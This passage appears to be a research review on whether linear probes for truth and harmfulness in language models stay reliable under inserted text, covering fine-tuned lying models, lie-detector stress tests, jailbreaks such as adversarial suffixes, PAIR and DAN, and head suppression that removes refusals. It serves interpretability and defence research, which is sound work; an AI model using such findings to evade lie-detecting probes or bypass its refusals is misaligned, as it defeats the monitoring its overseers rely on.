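The same probe could therefore recover from Bob's contexts most of the knowledge the models represented in Alice's. CCS recovered less than the supervised probes, but it rarely switched to tracking Bob's answers, and a CCS probe that did well on its training distribution usually did well in Bob's contexts too. This pattern doesn't hold everywhere, as Lampinen and colleagues showed with long conversations.

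When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on all the contexts together, including Bob's, its recovery on Bob's hard questions fell from 54% to 15%. The drop fits the warning from the Alice experiments, although the larger training set also contained harder questions. On Mistral 7B, varying the wording by mixing many prompt templates also reduced CCS's recovery, from 67% to about zero, while logistic regression's rose from 63% to 70%.

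### Why the middle layers did best

The correct answer and the model's output agree in Alice's contexts, so a probe trained on them could learn to follow either one. In Bob's contexts, probes in middle layers usually still followed the correct answer, while probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output, probably because the coming output isn't yet prominent in the middle layers.

Mallen and colleagues turned this into a rule for choosing a layer. They choose the earliest layer whose AUROC is at least 95% as far above chance as the best layer's. If the best AUROC is 0.90, the chosen layer needs at least 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.88. The rule uses only truthful contexts, so you can apply it without any known examples of the model giving a wrong answer.

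Jayabahu found a similar pattern in the game with allies and rivals. In the models where a probe trained on ally trials reversed on rival trials, it did so only in later layers, and the same kind of probe was perfect at an earlier layer.

UnifiedQA fits this pattern too, if Nandi and colleagues probed its encoder.

### Trained mistakes and prompted mistakes

Bob's name works somewhat like inserted text, because changing one word makes the model answer the same question differently. But the name has this effect only after fine-tuning, whereas a request for a wrong answer works on an unmodified model. The model has to interpret that request, and might do so by first working out the right answer. Bob's errors often don't require the right answer. For example, his verdict on a review depends only on a word list.

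The fine-tuning also rewarded correct answers for Alice on the same kinds of questions, which may have made right and wrong answers easier for a probe to tell apart than in an ordinary model. Swapping one name for another also changes far less of the input than a long conversation does, so the activations may have changed less.

One worry turns out to be minor. In the arithmetic datasets, Bob's name comes after the sum, so the model processes the whole sum before it meets the name. If the robustness depended on this, it should be weaker where the name comes first. The best probe recovered between 71% and 94% of the gap on the five arithmetic datasets, and between 77% and 98% on four of those where the name comes first. (In two others the models barely learned Bob's errors, so the percentages mean little.)

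Other kinds of fine-tuning do change the probe's reading. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares false facts given in a prompt with false facts that a model learned by fine-tuning on synthetic documents. On multiple-choice questions, truth probes favoured the false fact in both cases. When a system prompt told the model that it had been trained on false facts and encouraged it to scrutinise its beliefs, the prompted falsehoods weakened more than the trained ones. The synthetic documents present the falsehood as a fact about the world, whereas Bob's labels only teach the model what to answer for Bob. Mallen and colleagues' result therefore supports robustness only to the kind of fine-tuning used for Bob.

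### Training and testing in both directions

How much can a successful clean probe rely on a rival feature? Let $t$ be 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, and let $r$ be a rival feature that always equals $t$ on clean inputs, such as the answer the model is about to give. A probe that uses both has the score

$$s = a\,t + b\,r.$$

On clean inputs the probe's score is $(a+b)\,t$, so we can't tell from them how the weight divides between $a$ and $b$. If inserted text reverses the rival, the score becomes $(a-b)\,t$. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, every answer is still right, but the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.2. Perfect accuracy on altered inputs therefore shows only that the probe gives truth more weight than the rival. We can work out how the weight divides from the drop in margin, provided the text doesn't also change how strongly the activations represent $t$ and $r$.

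A fuller test is to train one truth probe on clean inputs and another on altered ones, then evaluate each on both kinds. If each probe does well on new examples of the kind it was trained on, its results on the other kind narrow down the possible explanations.

| Clean probe on altered inputs | Altered probe on clean inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | One direction separates true from false with and without the text |
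| Inaccurate | Accurate | A shared direction exists, but clean training mixed in a rival |
| Accurate | Inaccurate | The text added a cue that the altered probe learned instead |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The distinction moved, or both probes learned rivals |

An AUROC near 0 in a cross-test suggests that the probe follows a rival feature and that the inserted text reversed how this feature relates to the label. For example, a probe trained only on requests for wrong answers may have learned the reverse of the model's planned answer. It would then score far below chance on clean inputs.

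Nandi and colleagues trained probes on clean inputs and tested them on altered ones, but didn't run the reverse test. Long and colleagues trained and tested under the same instruction each time. Mallen and colleagues came closest to running the full set of tests. Besides the Alice-to-Bob test, they trained a probe on correct labels in Bob's contexts, and its AUROC on his hard questions was 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's contexts. They also trained probes on Bob's labels in his contexts and tested them in Alice's. Those probes didn't switch to following the model's correct answers either, so a feature can persist across contexts without representing truth. No study of misleading inserted text appears to have trained a truth probe on altered inputs alone and tested it on clean ones.

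Jayabahu's results show how easily the feature a clean probe follows can change. Two versions of Llama-3.1-8B learned the same game by the same method, but with different step and batch sizes. One learned to tell rivals the opposite of the truth on every trial. A probe trained on its ally trials had an AUROC of 0.056 on rival trials, because it followed the model's answer rather than the truth. The other version learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the truth, and the probe trained on its ally trials had an AUROC of 0.815 on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 in both models, so the true bit was readable in each.

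### The angle between the two directions

If a probe trained on clean inputs and one trained on altered inputs point in the same direction, they probably use the same feature. A large angle between them is harder to interpret, because very different directions can separate the same classes. The angle needs a baseline, such as the angle between two probes trained by the same method on separate halves of the clean data.

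The raw angle between two probes' weight vectors can also be misleading when some entries of the activation barely vary. For example, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) are 79 degrees apart. But if the first entry has a standard deviation of 1, the second has a standard deviation of 0.01, and they vary independently, the two probes' scores correlate above 0.99. Comparing the scores on the same inputs avoids this problem.

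In four reward-trained models, Jayabahu measured a cosine of 0.53 to 0.59 (an angle of 54 to 58 degrees) between the probe trained on allies and the one trained on both allies and rivals. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the probes were partly aligned, but one ranked rival trials perfectly and the other ranked them in reverse. Some of the alignment could come from overlap in their training data.

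In a milder case, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies a probe trained on plain statements to statements wrapped in a chat template, the fixed text that marks conversation turns. The probe's threshold needed adjusting, but its direction stayed the same. The paper also finds that a probe for claims people believed in a past era is nearly at right angles to the truth probe. This suggests that the two probes track different properties, although both separate endorsed statements from rejected ones.

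Adarsh and colleagues also measured angles with and without added context, but they measured them between differences for single statements instead of between trained probes. Nandi and colleagues did not report an angle for their insertions.

### Questions on which truth and a rival disagree

Testing a probe on examples where truth and a rival feature predict opposite answers is a more direct way to identify which feature it follows. Mallen and colleagues did this by scoring probes only on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers differ. Probes trained on Alice's contexts still tracked her answers in Bob's contexts, so they weren't succeeding merely because Bob is right about many questions.

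Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent version in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They used system prompts to give Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly as an ordinary assistant and incorrectly in persona. They then tested eight linear probes from earlier work on the resulting 8,916 responses.

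A probe could do well on these responses just by detecting the persona prompt, since every false answer had one and no true answer did. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also tested the probes with the true and false answers under the same persona prompt. Many of the probes failed, especially in this second test.

To find out what the probes were following, they built three more test sets, each with truth opposed to a different rival:

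- **Likelihood.** Earlier questions in the prompt have wrong answers because a scoring rule rewards them, so the model expects another wrong answer.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't require the character to say it.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the false answer follows this instruction while the true one uses round brackets.

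All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Many had learned a feature that correlated with truth in their training data, such as whether a response followed instructions. Some of the eight had trained on prompts that asked for honest or deceptive behaviour, so the comparison doesn't test only clean probes. Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three tests. They designed it with these competing features in mind, so a test by another group would be more convincing.

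Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions have a particular weakness. If a model lies with frequency $d_h$ under the honest instruction and $d_d$ under the deceptive one, and each instruction appears equally often, then the instruction matches the model's actual behaviour on a fraction

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-d_h) + d_d\big]$$

of the examples. With $d_h = 0.05$ and $d_d = 0.80$, that is 87.5%, so a probe that detects the instruction looks like a good lie detector. Jayabahu tested this by inserting responses that stated no answer at all and therefore couldn't be lies. The probes still separated the two instructions.

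Another possibility is that the probe follows the answer UnifiedQA would normally give, which we can roughly check using Nandi and colleagues' figures. Such a probe should fail on the clean questions that UnifiedQA gets wrong, but CCS was right on roughly 82% of those, so it probably wasn't just predicting the model's usual answer. The 82% estimate isn't exact, because the averages behind it imply a CCS accuracy of 85% instead of the reported 81%. This check also can't rule out that CCS followed a surface cue, such as cheerful words in a review.

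### Random probes and arbitrary labels

A trained probe has to outperform random probes on the altered inputs as well as the clean ones. Nandi and colleagues used 100 random probes. Mallen and colleagues drew ten million, used Alice's easy questions to choose each one's sign, and tested them on Bob's hard questions. Directions that separated the answers reasonably well were fairly common, and they included some that tracked the truth and others that tracked Bob's answers. Finding one robust direction is therefore weak evidence that the model has a single, special representation of truth.

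To test the fitting procedure instead, the experimenter assigns each input an arbitrary label unrelated to truth and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does as well on these labels as on the real ones, its accuracy mostly reflects the classifier's flexibility or some easily readable property of the text. Jayabahu traces this concern to Hewitt and Liang, who proposed such control tasks in 2019.

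No study appears to have run a standard control-label test on a truth probe under misleading inserted text. Farquhar and colleagues came closest by assigning the words "Banana" and "Shed" at random, but their prompts contained the label. A good test would train a probe on randomly labelled questions, then test it on the same questions with inserted text. If the probe still recovered the random labels, that would show that a probe can be stable under insertion without following a truth feature, as long as the activations for each question stay recognisable.

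### Steering along the probe's direction

These tests examine what can be read from the activations, whereas steering tests whether the model uses a direction. If steering along that direction has the same effect with and without the inserted text, the model probably uses it in both cases.

Mallen and colleagues reflected activations about their average along the probe's direction $w$, scaled to length 1:

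$$h' = h - 2\,\big(w^\top(h-\mu)\big)\,w.$$

If the average score is 1, the reflection moves a statement that scores 3 to −1 and one that scores −1 to 3. Each statement crosses to the other side of the average, whereas a constant push toward "true" would move them all in the same direction. In Bob's contexts, reflecting along the difference-in-means direction affected the models' answers much more than reflecting along the logistic-regression direction. But the effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes were most robust.

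Jayabahu instead added the same vector on every trial. In a Gemma-2-9B model trained to lie to every rival, adding the direction from the probe trained on both roles made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, although that probe predicted the true bit perfectly. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to lie, adding the direction from the equivalent probe moved the share of truthful answers on trials with a true bit of 1 between 37% and 52%. The probe trained on allies predicted the true bit much less accurately, but adding its direction moved that share between 16% and 93%. Adding the same vector every time can make the model answer "1" more often whatever the true bit is, so even the larger effect doesn't show that the model was using the truth.

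Adarsh and colleagues report that steering along their truth vectors reliably reversed the models' outputs when context was added, though those vectors may encode the planned answer as well as the truth. Nandi and colleagues did not steer along the CCS direction in UnifiedQA, so we don't know whether the model used the feature that the probe reliably detected. Steering has gone further with harmfulness and refusal directions, where researchers can steer along each one separately and see whether the model's judgement or its refusal changes.

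## Is a harmful request still recognised when the refusal is lost?

Jailbreak experiments test fairly directly whether inserted text changes a model's judgement, because the judgement and the response are easier to tell apart than with true-or-false questions. Harm and refusal usually go together, but chat models also refuse some harmless requests and comply with some plainly harmful ones. Those cases help show whether a probe tracks harm or refusal.

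The studies use two kinds of direction. A harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless requests, whether or not the model refuses them. The reading along a refusal direction is higher when the model declines a request. When jailbreak text makes a model comply, we would expect the refusal reading to fall, but the studies disagree on whether the harmfulness reading falls too.

### Two early results

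In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extracted a harmfulness reading from Vicuna-13B, an open-weight chat model. It correctly classified over 90% of held-out harmful and harmless instructions. They then added either a hand-written jailbreak, which bypassed the model's refusals about half the time, or an adversarial suffix (a machine-optimised string placed after the request), which did so in the vast majority of cases. The harmfulness reading stayed consistent under both, so they concluded that the model must comply with the request for some reason other than misclassifying it as harmless.

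Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction largely controls whether chat models refuse. To measure how an adversarial suffix affects this direction, they picked the eight attention heads (components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one) that contribute most to it on harmful requests. With the suffix present, those contributions fell sharply at the last token, compared with both no suffix and random suffixes. The heads' attention also moved from the harmful request to the suffix. The random suffixes show that extra text alone doesn't have the same effect.

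Both results can be true, since one is about harmfulness and the other about refusal. But researchers usually find both the harmfulness and refusal directions by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, so it isn't obvious why the two directions should differ.

### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that the difference comes from where the activation is read. Chat templates put special tokens after the user's request to mark the end of the turn and the start of the reply. They compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, including those markers. Activations at both positions can draw on the entire request.

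Removing the markers lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% for Llama2-Chat-7B, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama3-Instruct-8B, and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2-Instruct-7B. Some of the refusal therefore seems to form only after the request has ended.

To find out what each position represents, they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests to get one centre, $\mu_{\text{RH}}$, and those of accepted harmless requests to get another, $\mu_{\text{AH}}$. They then scored new activations at the same layer and position by

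$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{RH}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{AH}}).$$

A positive score means that the activation is closer to the centre of the refused harmful requests than to the centre of the accepted harmless ones. These centres differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the score could reflect either. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused, such as a question about how to "strangle options" to make money.

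| Test requests | Average score at the end of the request | Average score at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Positive | Negative |
| Harmless but refused | Negative | Positive |

The test cases grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the prompt, although on Llama2 the refusal pattern appeared only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring tokens, but the last token of the request was the only one where both kinds of case grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

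One weakness is that the accepted harmful requests probably differed between the two positions. For the end of the request, Zhao and colleagues could use requests that a model accepts when the markers are missing, and the two collections that also supplied the harmful centre contained many of these. For the end of the prompt, they needed a further collection, Sorry-Bench, because the models refused nearly everything in the other two. The first group could therefore have been closer to the harmful centre because its requests had similar wording or subject matter to those that defined the centre.

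Another experiment in the same paper avoids this overlap because its accepted harmful requests all come from Sorry-Bench, which wasn't used to compute the centres. It averages the score at the end of the request over all layers and classifies the request as harmful if the average is above zero.

| Model | Accepted harmful requests read as harmful | Refused harmless requests read as harmful |
|---|---|---|
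| Llama2 | 93.9% | 0% |
| Llama3 | 59.3% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2 | 54.6% | 8.4% |

The reading still separates the two groups in every model, but in two of the three it misses more than 40% of the harmful requests that the model accepted. Some of those misses may come from the cut-off of zero, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge may not be the best choice. Either way, the claim that models internally recognise the harmful requests they accept holds for many requests, but far from all.

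### Steering the judgement and the refusal separately

Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the difference in means at the end of the request, and the refusal direction as the difference in means at the end of the prompt. On Llama2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to the activations could make the models refuse harmless requests. On Llama3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, each at its best layer. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models.

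Steering along either direction can cause refusals, so you can't tell the two apart by checking whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the model should agree if it represents a request as more harmful. After each request, they asked whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

| Direction added | Plain harmless request | Harmless request plus the question |
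|---|---|---|
| None | Complies | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Refuses more often | "Certainly" more often |
| Refusal | Refuses more often | Mostly still "No" |

The refusal direction produced refusals in the first column and "No" in the second, as expected of a direction that only pushes the model towards negative wording. The harmfulness direction also produced refusals in the first column but produced "Certainly" in the second, so it seems to change how harmful the request appears to the model. The reverse test supported this interpretation, since subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests led models to answer "No" and subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

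The comparison isn't quite even, because Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question but the refusal direction to every token. They did this because adding the refusal direction only to the earlier tokens had almost no effect on Qwen2. That result gives a fairer comparison and also supports the view that the two directions are separate, although a direction found at the end of the prompt might do little at earlier tokens for other reasons.

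Different kinds of harm may also have different directions. On Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the equivalent refusal directions. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted this direction from requests in the same category, the answer was "No" 100% of the time, compared with 32% for the political campaigning direction and 52% for the average over all categories. A probe fitted on one kind of harm could therefore give a low reading on another even without a jailbreak.

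### The result depends on the jailbreak

Zhao and colleagues applied the same harmfulness reading to requests that had jailbroken each model. The table shows the share still read as harmful.

| Model | Adversarial suffix | Jailbreak template around the request | Persuasive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama3 | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

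The suffix column is the most relevant to inserted text, because a suffix leaves the original request unchanged. In that column, the request was almost always still read as harmful. A persuasive rewrite replaces the request with different text, so a lower harmfulness reading may be partly due to the new content.

Every request in this table is harmful, so a reading that flagged everything would score 100%. This is a real concern for Llama2, whose reading flagged about 65% of the safe messages in ToxicChat, a set of conversations between users and chatbots, compared with 20% for Qwen2 and 17% for Llama3. Zhao and colleagues don't report the reading for harmless requests with adversarial suffixes, so they can't rule out that a suffix raises the score simply because it looks strange. With a suffix, the last token of the request is inserted text, while the centres come from requests that end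 in ordinary words.

*HARC* (2026) also finds differences between attacks. It measures separate harmfulness and refusal directions while the model reads the prompt. The DAN attack lowered refusal and left harmfulness intact. PAIR made the harmfulness reading negative even though the refusal direction was active, and CodeAttack lowered both until the prompts looked much like harmless ones.

Once the model began its reply, both readings recovered strongly under DAN and PAIR and partially under CodeAttack. *HARC* interprets this as the model recognising harm again. But by then the model has started producing harmful text, and the probe might be detecting that text instead of a judgement about the original request.

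### Attention heads that stay active

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) examined which parts of the network attack text affects. They found the refusal direction in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, then traced it backwards to calculate how much each attention head contributes to it. They compared benign requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and the same harmful requests with attacks that succeeded.

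To compare two distributions of a head's scores, $p_1$ and $p_2$, they used the overlap

$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x), p_2(x)\big)\,dx,$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. They first kept the heads whose scores for benign and harmful requests overlapped by less than 0.5. Among these, a head counted as stable if its scores with and without an attack overlapped by more than 0.5. They sorted the rest by whether the attack lowered or raised their average score.

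| Model | Heads analysed | Stable | Lowered by attacks | Raised by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 416 | 80 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 480 | 43 | 20 | 19 |

Of the heads that distinguished harmful from benign requests, 68% were stable in Llama-3 and 52% in Llama-2. The cut-off is generous, since a head can count as stable even if its two distributions differ in almost half their mass. The lowered heads were mostly in layers 0 to 3, and the raised heads were mainly in layers 5 to 12. When Yin and colleagues suppressed a small number of the lowered heads, the models complied with most requests they normally refuse. Changing random heads had far less effect, so the lowered heads help cause refusals.

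Next, they split each head's score into contributions from the harmful request and from the attack text. The request contributed about the same to the lowered and raised heads, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The difference between the two groups came from the attack text, whose median contribution was about −1.5 to the lowered heads and +1.5 to the raised ones, in units of each head's standard deviation on benign requests.

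Yin and colleagues call the surviving activity "robust harmful features", but the token results make that name doubtful for the raised heads. Those heads respond mainly to the attack text, so they may be detecting suspicious phrasing. A harmless request inside the same attack text would test this, but none of the three input types combined the two. Yin and colleagues also selected the raised heads for being active under attack. For both reasons, the stable heads are better evidence that harmful features persist under attack.

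Under attack, average activity in the middle layers, measured by absolute score, was 44% lower than for plain harmful requests in Llama-2 and 28% lower in Llama-3. Much of the activity therefore remained, but some of it may not have favoured refusal, because an absolute score ignores sign and counts heads that push strongly against refusal as active.

The head analysis uses few attacks. Out of about 10,000 attack samples, Yin and colleagues kept only 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3, which they describe as roughly 2–3%. Excluding failed attacks makes sense, because they can't show what remains after a successful one. But the attacks that succeed against well-defended models may not be typical, and the sample is too small to draw many conclusions about individual attack types.

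### A detector that beats the model's refusals

Yin and colleagues also built a detector that combines many internal scores without training a classifier. They compared it with using the model's own refusals to detect harmful requests, and scored both by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. On SALAD-Bench, one of their tests with adversarial prompts, Gemma-2B's refusals scored 0.270 and the detector scored 0.976.

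The detector's score is impressive, but Gemma-2B's macro-F1 of 0.270 is odd. Yin and colleagues report that the test sets contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. A model that never refused would get an F1 of 0 on the harmful class and 0.667 on the harmless class, for a macro-F1 of 0.333. To score lower than that, Gemma-2B must have refused a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects refusals of harmless prompts as well as missed attacks.

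The results also vary a lot by model. On SALAD-Bench, the detector scored 0.964 on Llama-3-8B, whose own refusals scored 0.887, but only 0.649 on Llama-2-7B, whose refusals scored 0.581. On WildJailbreak, another adversarial test, the detector scored 0.880 on Llama-2-7B, slightly below the 0.885 for the model's own refusals. Llama-2-7B is one of the two models in which Yin and colleagues found the persistent heads, so persistent activity doesn't guarantee a useful detector.

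### Evidence that perceived harmfulness falls

The best evidence for the other side comes from *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026). To extend the early Vicuna result, which covered only one model and two jailbreaks, they used 26 jailbreak types, 352 harmful prompts and seven chat models. To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question into a harmless one with most of the same words, then took the difference in means between the harmful and harmless questions at what they call the last instruction token. The close match in wording helps because it leaves fewer surface differences for the direction to pick up.

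Successful jailbreaks lowered the cosine similarity with this direction in most of the models. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. But Ball and colleagues found no clear relation between the size of the drop and how often a jailbreak works. One of the two jailbreak types with the largest drops succeeded on only 33% of prompts on Vicuna 13B, while a type with a small drop on Qwen1.5 14B succeeded on about 96%.

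The lack of a relation between the drop and the success rate is hard to interpret, because Ball and colleagues measured the drop only on successful jailbreaks, whereas the success rate covers all attempts. A jailbreak that rarely works might still cause a large drop when it succeeds.

Cosine similarity can also fall when the harmfulness reading itself hasn't changed. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

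$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{v^\top h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

If $v^\top h$ stays at 5 while other content in the prompt increases the length of $h$ from 10 to 15, the cosine falls from 0.5 to 0.33. A linear probe would give the same score both times. Zhao and colleagues classify by the sign of $s(h)$, which a change in length can't alter.

A steering experiment gives firmer evidence that the harmfulness direction matters. For each jailbreak type, Ball and colleagues averaged the change it makes to the model's activations. Subtracting this average from the activations of other successful jailbreaks restored most refusals, which suggests that different jailbreaks share a mechanism. They then removed the harmfulness direction from the average before subtracting it. If jailbreaks work partly by reducing activations along that direction, this subtraction should restore fewer refusals.

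| Model | Attacks still successful, full correction | Attacks still successful, harmfulness removed from the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% |

The correction did become much weaker in three of these four models, but it still worked better than subtracting a random vector, after which 61% to 80% of attacks succeeded. Something else therefore also contributes. In MPT 7B, the harmfulness direction made almost no difference.

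These results are strong evidence that jailbreaks make requests look less harmful only if the direction tracks harmfulness, and it may track refusal instead. Ball and colleagues checked the direction by showing that adding it makes models refuse harmless questions, but adding Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction does the same. The token position also raises some doubt. Zhao and colleagues find that models encode refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, and they list an earlier version of Ball and colleagues' work among studies that read that token. Ball and colleagues also tried a second direction averaged over all tokens, because Arditi and colleagues had linked the end-of-instruction markers to refusal. The drops were smaller with that direction in every model except MPT 7B.

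### Attacks as the removal of a refusal feature

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) compared the refusal direction with the average change in activations caused by each of four attacks. The changes pointed away from refusal far more than chance would predict in all but the earliest layers of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

They then ran the successful attacks again while holding the refusal component at its usual level for harmful requests. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1 and $\bar r$ is the average component along it for harmful requests without an attack, the correction is

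$$h' = h - \hat r\,\hat r^\top h + \bar r.$$

For example, if that component is normally 5 and the attack lowers it to 1, the correction sets it back to 5. This correction almost completely disabled all four attacks.

This is good evidence that the attacks depend on lowering the refusal component. But Yu and colleagues also call this component a predictor of harmfulness and say that removing it makes malicious prompts look more benign. That doesn't follow from the evidence. Adding a refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so the refusals may return without any change in how harmful the request looks to the model.

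### Probes that read "Sure" and "cannot"

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) trained three kinds of linear classifier to separate harmful from safe prompts at the last token. On Llama2-7b, all three approached 99% accuracy from about layer 10 onwards. The paper then applied these clean probes to seven types of jailbreak on five models.

In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe. In deeper layers, the results varied by attack. On Llama2-7b, some jailbreaks were classified as safe in every layer, while others were classified as harmful again by the final layers. He et al. conclude that jailbreaks deceive the model's perception of harmfulness. The early results only weakly support this, because they mostly come from layers before the probes reached their best accuracy.

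To see what the probes had learned, He and colleagues looked up which vocabulary words each probe's direction most favoured. For two of the three probes, the safe end gave words such as "Sure" and "certain", and the harmful end gave "cannot" and, in one case, "Sorry". They take this to confirm that the directions represent safety. But these words begin replies rather than describe requests, so a probe at the last token that points towards "cannot" probably tracks the coming refusal at least as much as the harm.

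He and colleagues also found correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between the probe readings and shifts in components that promote compliance or refusal. The two measures are not fully independent, because the researchers identified those components using words decoded from the probe directions. The researchers also warn that high probe accuracy doesn't show that a model relies on the separation when it refuses.

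Their results also contain some evidence that recognition persists. Some successful jailbreaks stayed close to the harmful group. The model sometimes refused first and then answered anyway. For similar shifts in the components, the probes scored these prompts as less safe than prompts the model answered directly.

### Two directions under one name

| Study | Where it reads | What it compares to find the direction | Result under attack |
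|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Last token of the request | Refused harmful and accepted harmless requests | Usually harmful with suffixes, mixed for other attacks |
| Yin and colleagues | End of the instruction, one head at a time | Simple harmful and benign requests | 52–68% of the relevant heads stable |
| Ball and colleagues | "Last instruction token", middle layer | Harmful questions and closely matched harmless ones | Lower in most models |
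| Yu and colleagues | Last token of the user's turn | Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | Moves towards harmless |
| He and colleagues | Last token of the prompt | Harmful and safe prompts in matched pairs | Mostly safe in early layers, divided in later ones |

Much of the conflict comes from calling two different directions "harmfulness". In all five studies, the harmful examples used to find the direction are mostly ones the model refuses, and the harmless examples are mostly ones it accepts. The labels therefore can't separate harmfulness from refusal, just as clean questions can't separate truth from the answer a model is about to give. The direction the method finds then depends heavily on the token position.

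The studies by Yu and colleagues and by He and colleagues are the clearest cases of confusing harmfulness with refusal. They take their readings at or near the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues find mainly refusal. Their main result, that jailbreaks lower this reading, is compatible with a harmfulness signal that survives earlier in the prompt. Yin and colleagues write about harmful features but trace the refusal direction. Their stable heads therefore show that part of the refusal signal survives a successful attack, but not whether a separate harmfulness signal does.

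Differences in naming don't fully explain the results. Ball and colleagues' direction may mix harmfulness with refusal, but their matched questions suggest that it doesn't represent refusal alone. The two studies that measure harmfulness and refusal separately still find jailbreaks that lower measured harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues find this with persuasive rewriting, and *HARC* finds it with PAIR and CodeAttack. The results also depend on the model. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested harmful requests rephrased to look innocent on two models. The jailbreaks succeeded 70% of the time on both, but the features for harm behaved differently in each.

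The choice of layer is another source of disagreement. In *HARC*, harmfulness and refusal are separate directions only in some layers and merge into one elsewhere. A probe in a layer where they merge will show both falling together, whatever position it reads. This could also make a mid-layer result differ from an average over all layers, which Zhao and colleagues use for their classification.

Adversarial suffixes leave the request itself unchanged, and their effects differ by token position. At the end of the request, the reading still indicated harm in 91% to 100% of Zhao and colleagues' cases. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports that suffixes shift safety-related features towards their opposites at the final special token before the reply. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was in a feature for fulfilling requests written in cipher, so the model may partly be treating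 the odd string as a coded message. Both results are consistent with suffixes changing what the model prepares to do more than how it interprets the request.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that if a model still represents the harm, the repair should target the link between that representation and the refusal, whereas a damaged representation calls for more or better safety training. Refusal rates look the same in both cases. The paper tried to tell them apart with a probe transferred from other prompts, but the result didn't hold up and was withdrawn.

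## Do probes carry over to kinds of inserted text absent from training?

In the jailbreak studies, harmfulness scores that stayed high under adversarial suffixes often fell under persuasive rewriting. This is a problem for anyone who uses a probe to screen inputs, because they can't know in advance what text people will insert. A probe that works on some kinds of text in testing often fails on other kinds later, though varied training data helps a lot.

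### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Researchers usually test malicious-input probes by pooling several datasets, training on most of the examples, chosen at random, and testing on the rest. Fomin (2026) argues in *When Benchmarks Lie* that this overstates how well the probes transfer, because every dataset in the test set also contributed training examples.

If the malicious examples all come from a collection of long role-play prompts and the harmless ones all come from an archive of office emails, a probe that detects only email formatting will classify the whole test set correctly. But it will also classify malicious emails as harmless.

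Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this shortcut. With datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$, the experimenter trains $K$ probes, each on all the datasets but one, and tests each probe on the dataset it missed:

$$\text{score}_i = \text{Metric}\big(f_{-i},\, D_i\big),$$

where $f_{-i}$ is the probe trained without $D_i$.

Fomin did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. They include harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs, and harmless text. The table gives the AUROC of logistic-regression probes under both kinds of test.

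| Model | Random split | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

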